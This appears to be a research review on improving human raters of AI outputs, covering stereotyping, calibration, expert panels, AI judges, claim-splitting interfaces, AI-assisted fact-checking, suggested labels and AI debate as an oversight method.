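Explaining how something works can show people gaps in their knowledge, and Meyers and colleagues tested whether this makes them listen more to experts. In five online studies, participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with an economic claim, such as that trade with China makes most Americans better off. They then saw the same opinions, attributed to either economists or members of the public, and rated the claim again.

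Without an explanation task, people moved about as far towards the public's view as towards the economists'. In the second study, after explaining in detail how trade with China affects the American economy, participants moved 0.33 points towards the economists' view and 0.11 towards the public's. The same happened when people instead explained how recycling or a helicopter works.

The fifth study was the best test, because it randomly assigned some participants to copy out a text instead of writing an explanation. Those who explained moved 0.17 points further towards the economists than towards the public, compared with 0.12 points for those who copied. The difference was not statistically significant. The explanation group ended with 246 people and the copying group with 403, probably because many gave up when they had to write an explanation.

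Explaining had a clear effect when the researchers combined all five studies, but they could not detect one when they combined only the last two. Most of the five-study comparison is between people in different studies, not people randomly assigned to different tasks.

An explanation task for raters is a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it is weak. A rater who tries to explain how ibuprofen affects blood pressure may realise that she needs to look it up. But the studies measured whom people listened to, not whether they were right or stereotyped less. The task would also add several minutes to each label and might lead some raters to quit, so a developer would do best to try it first on technical prompts.

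### Feedback, reminders and clearer instructions

Known-answer items can train raters as well as test them, just as players in Zhou and colleagues' capital-city game learned from feedback when to trust an AI system. After each item, raters could see whether they were right and how their stated confidence affected their Brier score.

The practice items need to be about as hard as the real ones. People tend to be underconfident on easy items, so practising on those could teach raters to raise their confidence and make them even more overconfident on hard prompts. Developers could make hard items by asking specialists to spend an hour on each answer, or by adding a subtle error to a correct answer.

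Feedback on facts will not necessarily reduce stereotyping, because a rater can be well calibrated about drug interactions and still think of surgeons as men. Swapping the genders in the surgeon stories, as described earlier, would reveal the stereotype even when no correct answer is known. The developer could then show the raters how their choices changed.

A general reminder that stereotypes can affect judgement would help only raters who can notice when stereotypes are affecting theirs. Dunning and Sherman's results suggest that good intentions are not enough. The Louvain participants thought they were using facts about the man himself, so they would have had no reason to think the reminder applied to them. It could even make such raters more confident that they have judged fairly.

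It might work better to ask raters about their evidence, for example "What do you know about this user apart from his job?" A rater with nothing to write may realise how little she knows. This is an inference from the theory, and raters may still answer with irrelevant facts. Someone who has read that the archivist is 58 and lives in Leeds could cite both, although neither helps her choose a plan.

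Clearer instructions can greatly increase agreement, at least in other kinds of annotation. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 published political science studies. In one task, their agreement was about 0.27, on a scale like the one for HelpSteer2. They then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, classified the same 100 texts again and reached 0.64. Other people might have improved less, because the three wrote the new rules themselves after seeing the texts.

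Instructions can also raise agreement by spreading a bias. If raters must choose the plan that best suits "someone like the user", they may agree more because they all apply the same stereotype. A rule to ignore the user's job unless the prompt makes it relevant would increase agreement without this risk.

### Discussion and more time

Discussion helps if one person in a group knows something the others do not. A rater who knows about diuretics could tell the others why the ibuprofen answers are incomplete, whereas she would probably lose a vote. AISI cites earlier research in which discussion had outsize effects on a group's accuracy, and asks whether the same happens when people rate AI outputs.

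Discussion could also spread a mistake. The rater with 90% confidence may persuade the two with 60%, even if she is right only 55% of the time. A group that shares a stereotype may become surer of it, because each member hears the others agree. Once raters have talked, their errors are no longer independent, so their labels contain less information. Developers should therefore record each rater's choice and confidence before and after the discussion. They can then use known-answer items to check whether talking helped, and whether the most confident or the best-informed rater tends to prevail.

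More time per label means fewer labels for the same money. Suppose that raters with three minutes are right 65% of the time. If three of them judge a pair independently, their majority is right about 72% of the time, so a single rater who gets all nine minutes has to do better than 72% to be worth the same wages. But if the three raters make the same mistakes, their majority may be right only 65% of the time, and the single rater has to beat only 65%. Extra time is therefore more worth paying for when raters share errors, provided that the rater can use it to find something new.

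AISI adds that people should decide quickly when a choice is very easy or so hard that further thought won't help. A rater without medical training gains little by rereading the ibuprofen answers for ten minutes, but she might find the missing interaction if she spent that time searching. To follow this advice, she would have to recognise which kind of choice she faced, and an overconfident rater will treat some hard choices as easy.

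### Experts, crowdworkers and mixed panels

Specialists can notice errors that other raters lack the knowledge to see. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's contractors required raters to have a relevant degree for science prompts, software engineering work experience for code prompts, and fluency in the relevant language for non-English prompts. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions took part. They could search the web to check facts but not use language models.

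Reward models trained on the resulting 40,000 or so comparisons scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests, about ten points above the best earlier results. But the new dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessor, so the improvement can't be credited to expertise alone. After filtering, agreement was no higher among the science and code specialists than among the general raters (0.89 to 0.90 for all three groups), though the groups judged different prompts.

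Expert raters can be overconfident even in their own field. Atir and colleagues found that knowledge reduces overclaiming but that thinking of oneself as an expert increases it. A developer should therefore select raters by their results on questions with known answers as well as by their degrees. A degree in pharmacology is also no reason to expect a rater to hold fewer stereotypes about archivists or women.

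Nakamura and colleagues, all doctoral students, compared their own classifications with those of 165 American crowdworkers and 13 language models. On the seven tasks where the students agreed with each other most, the average agreement among them was 0.61. Agreement between the students and each model was between 0.47 and 0.64 for all but the oldest model. Crowdworkers consistently agreed with the students less than the models did.

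This is recent evidence that developers shouldn't assume crowdworkers are more reliable than models. However, the standard was the judgement of three students with no special training for the tasks, so the result does not show that the models were right. The crowdworkers classified only 20 texts each, half of them chosen because the models disagreed about them most. They also sorted political texts into categories rather than choosing the better of two answers.

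Mixed panels address stereotypes more directly than expertise does, because opposite biases largely cancel out. But a mixed panel does not help if all its members share the stereotype. It also helps little if the developer then keeps only the three most similar labels, since that can discard the labels from the people who made the panel mixed.

### AI judges as replacements

Language models are cheaper than people and don't get tired, so developers increasingly use them as judges. But they tend to make errors on the same texts as people do. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, on the tasks with higher reliability, models matched a student's classification 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, but only 66% when they did not. An AI judge therefore adds less new information to a human panel than its accuracy suggests.

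AI judges can also be overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models a question and a possible answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own earlier reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. On a test of academic knowledge, the average difference was between 16 and 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked.

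This bias may matter less when a judge compares two answers, because both normally appear in the user's message. It could still affect how sure the judge is of its own verdict. A developer who weights AI judges by their confidence could show each judge its verdict as if it were someone else's, then ask how likely it is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a change of this kind improved calibration on exam questions, but they did not test it on preference judgements. The models they used are also small compared with the strongest current ones.

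Developers can train a judge to report how divided people are instead of naming a winner. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, asked a judge for the probability $p$ that a rater would prefer answer B, and rewarded it with

$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise. This is one minus the Brier score for a single judgement. If 70% of raters prefer B, the judge earns the most on average by reporting 70%, even though each label it sees is only a win or a loss.

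With this reward, a version of Google's Gemma 2 agreed with the majority verdict 87% of the time, up from 78% when the researchers asked the untrained model for its confidence. Its calibration error fell from 11.8 to 8.8 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which doesn't require retraining the judge, did slightly better on calibration (8.3 points) but agreed with the majority less often (81%). The trained judge's verdicts also depended less on which answer came first.

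Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, simulated the raters in this training using different personas, so the results show that one model can learn to predict another's simulated panel. Li and colleagues also tested the judge on a separate set of human labels, where it agreed with people 73% of the time.

An AI judge that predicts raters perfectly will reproduce any bias they share. If raters choose the better surgeon story only 45% of the time because they think of surgeons as men, a perfectly calibrated judge will predict 45%. User profiles may also skew an AI judge's choices, since language models tend to treat more of a profile as relevant than people do. Before replacing raters with an AI judge, a developer should test it on the same swapped pairs the raters see and check whether its choice changes with the surgeon's gender or the user's job.

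## Which interfaces and forms of AI help make raters better judges?

Developers who keep human raters also decide what those raters see while they judge. The interface can help by supplying a fact they lacked or by making a fact in the answers easier to notice. Material that does neither just gives raters more to read and, like the pseudorelevant facts about Lisa, may make them more confident without improving their evidence. Most of the experiments described here report either accuracy or confidence but not both, and none measured whether raters stereotyped less.

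### Names and dialect

Hiding names, jobs and other signs of group membership can prevent some stereotyping, even if raters don't notice their own assumptions. For example, a rater who never learns that the user is an archivist can't choose the quiet plan because of the user's job. Although hiding these details gives the rater no new knowledge, it removes information that could make her feel informed when she isn't.

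Sometimes the same details matter. A rater judging the ibuprofen answers should know if the user is 75, because the drug is riskier for older people. When developers can't tell in advance whether a detail is relevant, they could have the rater choose without it, then reveal it and let her revise her choice. If she switches to the quiet plan after learning that the user is an archivist, the developers can see that this detail changed her mind.

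Removing a name leaves other clues to who wrote a text, such as pronouns, place names and dialect. Rewriting the text to remove these clues may make it awkward, as may have happened with Mire and colleagues' software translations.

Raters may need more information to judge text written in dialect. In African American English, "he be working" means that he usually works, not that he is working right now. A rater who doesn't know this may mark the sentence as a mistake, or misjudge whether a chatbot understood it. In Sap and colleagues' study, some of the raters who found harmless dialect posts offensive may have misread them.

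Developers could add a note about what a dialect phrase means or a note about who probably wrote the post. A note about meaning gives the rater knowledge she can apply to the text. A note about the writer might also lead her to read the post more charitably, but it draws her attention to a social group and could bring a stereotype to mind. An experimenter could compare the two by showing raters the same posts with either note or neither, and asking speakers of the dialect which labels are right.

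### Answers broken into claims

Raters who compare two long answers have to remember one while they read the other. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an interface that makes this easier. GPT-4 splits each answer into short claims, each with one piece of information. The interface lists the claims from both answers side by side, prints less relevant ones in lighter grey and draws lines between similar ones. According to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), raters can also select a keyword to see all the claims about it from both answers. Raters can still read the full answers.

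With the ibuprofen answers, the kidney warning would appear in one list with no matching claim in the other, so a rater would probably notice the omission. But the rater would not learn about the danger of diuretics from the lists, because neither answer mentions it and the interface only shows what the answers contain.

In the main experiment, 160 people recruited online each judged five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. The pairs came from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness, and the researchers counted a choice as accurate if it matched the existing label. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it. Participants took an average of 18 seconds longer per pair with DxHF.

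The improvement is worth the 18 seconds. If raters using the ordinary display made errors independently, a majority of three would match the label about 67% of the time, roughly as often as one rater with DxHF. The researchers excluded people who spent less than ten seconds on a response, so two extra labels would take at least 20 seconds and probably much longer.

However, the experiment used only ten pairs, so the result may depend on which ten the researchers picked. They also removed pairs that required specialist knowledge, including a question about how a rock turns into a crystal, so the experiment doesn't show whether DxHF helps raters who lack the knowledge to judge an answer. "Accuracy" here means agreement with an earlier crowdworker, who may have been wrong or biased.

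Participants rated their confidence after each choice. When Shi and colleagues looked separately at people who were less than fully certain, they found a larger gain in accuracy of 6.4 percentage points. But DxHF may itself have changed how certain people felt, so the choices compared in this analysis may differ in other ways too. Some participants said the tool made them more confident, but we cannot tell from their comments whether their confidence rose by more than their accuracy.

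A smaller experiment with 36 people removed one feature at a time. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63.0% without the grey shading. Each version received 108 judgements, so the differences from the full interface are one and four correct judgements, too few to show which feature helps.

The shading could also do harm. If the software classed the kidney warning as barely relevant to back pain, it would print the most important claim in pale grey. One participant warned that people might study the claims without reading the whole text, and Shi and colleagues accept that the design is unsuited to judging tone, style or coherence. The shading would probably do little about stereotypes in the surgeon stories, where the rater's impression of the whole story matters most.

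### Evidence with and without a verdict

An AI assistant can add knowledge by looking things up. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how much of such an assistant's work raters should see. Raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about the claims and gave a verdict.

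The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers focused on these 280 sentences because a developer could leave the rest to the assistant.

They then showed different parts of the assistant's output to separate groups of about 70 raters:

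| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | Accuracy when its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no detectable change) |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower |
| All of these and the assistant's confidence | 84% | Significantly lower |
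| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Overall, raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were not detectably more accurate than people who worked alone. They gained about 15 percentage points in accuracy when the assistant was right. But it was right on about 60% of these sentences, so a loss of about 23 points when it was wrong would cancel that gain.

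Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, and only search results with quotations detectably raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence is fairly weak, because the p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for nine tests. The study also found stronger evidence that showing raters a verdict with reasoning misleads them when the verdict is wrong (p < 0.001).

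An earlier study by Si and colleagues (2023) had similar results. Jain and colleagues report that people in that study who saw retrieved passages did not rely too much on the AI system. Explanations for both sides also reduced over-reliance, but made people trust the system too little when it was right. Si and colleagues' main conclusion, stated in their title, is that language models help people verify facts "except when they are convincingly wrong".

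Raters' need for help also changed with practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and the assistant's confidence, made raters less accurate than they were without help. A developer who tests an interface on beginners may therefore choose one that makes experienced raters less accurate.

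Jain and colleagues also combined the assistant's verdicts on the sentences it was confident about with people's majority verdicts on the rest. The combined verdicts were right 89.3% of the time when people worked alone and 91.3% when they saw quotations. Practice may explain part of the two-point gain, because the second figure came from a later experiment open to earlier participants, and practised raters without assistance eventually reached 90.3%. The researchers chose the assistant's confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the combination's advantage over the assistant alone could be smaller on new sentences.

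Jain and colleagues used accuracy, not confidence, to judge whether raters relied too much on the assistant. Seeing quotations could have made raters more accurate but also overconfident, since web searches can inflate people's estimates of their own knowledge.

For the ibuprofen question, the rater could learn about diuretics from a quoted drug leaflet, but not from any rearrangement of the two answers. If the assistant picks only passages that support one answer, though, she may feel well informed, like the people who read half of the arguments about the school merger. For the Saturday plans, the rater has nothing to look up about this particular user. A search for what archivists enjoy would return generalisations, which she might mistake for evidence about him.

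### Suggested labels

Some tools show raters an AI-chosen label and ask them to check it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled extracts from community conversations by theme. The main part used 200 extracts from New York conversations about Covid-19 and vaccines, with 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends.

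One group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels, either as plain text, as text identified as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each extract, and the researchers assigned a label if at least three of the five chose it.

The suggestions did not save time. People spent an average of 54 seconds on each extract without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the increase may be due to answering an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

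People who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers. They also felt that they understood the task and the community's concerns better, and that they could explain those concerns better. But they failed simple checks of understanding about as often as the group without suggestions. Each person had only two checks, on labels that almost everyone had agreed on in an earlier test, so the checks could have missed a moderate change in understanding.

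The added confidence may therefore be a false sense of knowing the community, unless the suggestions taught the crowdworkers something the checks did not cover. Even if it is false, social judgeability theory does not predict that they would stereotype an individual New Yorker, because they felt informed about a group, not a particular person.

The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them. The group without suggestions applied the label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data to 4 extracts, while the group that saw plain-text suggestions applied it to 19. An analyst could therefore reach quite different conclusions about why people in this community got vaccinated.

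This also distorts evaluations of the AI system. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the crowd's using the F1 score, which penalises both missing and unnecessary labels and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's plain-text suggestions.

The experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse, because the themes are open to interpretation. GPT-4's suggestions may have included things that hurried crowdworkers missed. But five people who accept the same suggestion aren't giving five independent opinions, so adding raters won't remove a stereotype in the suggestion. Having raters choose before they see the suggestion might help, since Jain and colleagues cite research in which making an initial decision reduced over-reliance on AI advice.

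### When AI help improves the training data

Another project got better results by giving people AI tools. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people and language models check the labels on public preference pairs, then trained reward models on the checked data. Checking by language models alone raised the reward models' average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

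In a further comparison, the same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs under different conditions:

| What annotators had | Average reward-model score |
|---|---|
| No additional data (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also a strict protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

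Reward models trained on the three sets before this checking differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain in the second row could be due to chance differences between the sets. The 3.2-point gain in the last row is too large for that, but it does not show which part of the protocol helped, because the annotators received the tools and the stricter rules together.

Schroeder and colleagues gave people a finished label, which they could accept with little effort. Liu and colleagues instead required annotators to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run code, and prohibited them from leaving the decision entirely to a language model. A rater who runs the faulty median function on 1, 2, 3 and 4 learns something about the function, whereas a highlighted label shows only what the AI system would choose.

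The tasks also differed. Many preference pairs contain facts or code that a tool can check, but a search engine can't determine whether a New Yorker's remark expresses mistrust or fear.

The two studies also measured different things. Schroeder and colleagues recorded how confident people felt and how closely their labels matched the model's, while Liu and colleagues recorded how well the labels trained a reward model. Liu and colleagues did not measure the annotators' confidence or how often they simply agreed with an AI assistant, so the annotators could have become overconfident and still produced better training data. If the benchmarks reflect the assistants' preferences, agreeing with the assistants might have raised the scores. But the gain was tiny when language models did the checking alone, which suggests that this was not the main reason for the improvement.

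NVIDIA barred its HelpSteer3 raters from using language models. This kept them from copying a model's rating, but also from getting help with tests and searches. A compromise would be to let an assistant run code and find sources but not recommend an answer.

### Critiques and debate

An AI system can also help raters by criticising an answer. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that finds mistakes in code, did better than individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

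In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. The idea depends on true arguments being easier to defend than false ones. Jain and colleagues summarize earlier studies with human judges as showing that debate helps only when the debaters have information the judge lacks, such as the contents of a text the judge cannot read.

Many of these studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues for one answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the consultant in such studies is usually told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges who always believe the consultant are then right only 50% of the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. An ordinary AI system argues for the answer it thinks is right. If it is right 75% of the time, judges who always believe it will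 be too, so a debate has to do better than that to be useful.

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 online participants four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could talk to GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. It had answered three of the four questions correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers, as in a one-round debate.

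Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. Those who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, a difference that may be due to chance. On the questions the model got wrong, however, readers of both arguments were more accurate. This was an exploratory result that the researchers had not predicted.

Reading the two arguments also made people more sceptical of the model. Talking to the model typically multiplied the odds that participants gave its answer by about five if they had not read the arguments and by about three if they had. But participants who had read the arguments had worse Brier scores. The model was right on most questions, so trusting it was usually right. A good Brier score therefore doesn't show that a rater can recognise an AI system's mistakes.

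In 72 conversations, the participant ended up with the right answer even though the model had been wrong when asked directly. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or used information in those replies to work out the answer. Looking for contradictions may not work with stronger models, whose replies can be wrong without being contradictory.

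### Research that confirms a wrong answer

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Everyone first read GPT-4's argument for its answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions, generated by GPT-4, that they could research to check the argument.

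The lists of suggested questions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. In the first wave of the experiment, the group with lists did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. Better suggestions might have worked, since specialists thought that only about 40% of those on the lists would lead a layperson's research in a useful direction.

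After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the wave with bonuses. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

An example shows why this is a mistake and not just bad luck. Suppose a search finds a supporting page for 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Finding such a page should double the odds that the answer is right, and finding none should cut them to a third. For wrong answers, the average change in the log-odds is then

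$$0.4 \log 2 + 0.6 \log \tfrac{1}{3} \approx -0.38$$

so confidence in them should fall on average. Someone who counts the supporting pages but ignores the failed searches leaves out the second term, and her log-odds rise by 0.28. More research of this kind will make her surer of a wrong answer.

The participants gave some weight to unfavourable evidence. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones.

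Recchia and colleagues also hired ten people to answer the questions by web search without seeing GPT-4's arguments. They too averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Reading the AI system's answer first may have pulled people's scores towards its own score of 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. Ten people are too few to be sure, but if this is right, developers who show raters an AI verdict before they begin could lose the benefit of their best raters' skill.

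### A second look at an earlier success

Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people were less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the model. The same pattern appeared in a replication.

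They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they already knew and trusted the model on the others. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions. The model gets 12 of those 20 right and 60 of the other 80, so it scores 72 on its own. If the person answers her 20 and copies the model on the rest, she scores 80 without evaluating any of its arguments. A newer model that gets all 20 of her questions right, and still gets 60 of the others, also scores 80 on its own, so working together no longer improves the score.

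Longer conversations may also have gone badly because people talked longer about harder questions, so the pattern does not prove that cross-examining the model was useless. Recchia and colleagues accept that their explanation accounts for only part of the earlier success. It does not explain why people also beat the model on questions about long passages, where they could contribute their own reading of the text.

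### Judges with beliefs of their own

Recchia and colleagues showed their participants which answer a usually reliable system had chosen, which gave them a reason to favour it. They warn that judges may have this bias even without seeing the system's answer, if they can guess it. A stereotype could have a similar effect. A rater who thinks of archivists as quiet may favour the quiet plan before she reads anything else, then give more weight to whatever supports it.

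To test whether debate helps raters who stereotype a social group, researchers could first measure judges' beliefs about that group, as Davani and colleagues did before collecting hate-speech labels. The researchers could then show the same debate to judges who hold the stereotype strongly and to judges who don't. If debate helps, the two sets of judges should move closer together in their choices and confidence.

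What the debaters argue would matter as much as the format. In a debate over the Saturday plans, one debater could point out that nothing in the prompt except the user's job suggests he wants a quiet day. The other could reply that archivists tend to be introverts, and a judge who already believes this may find the reply more convincing.
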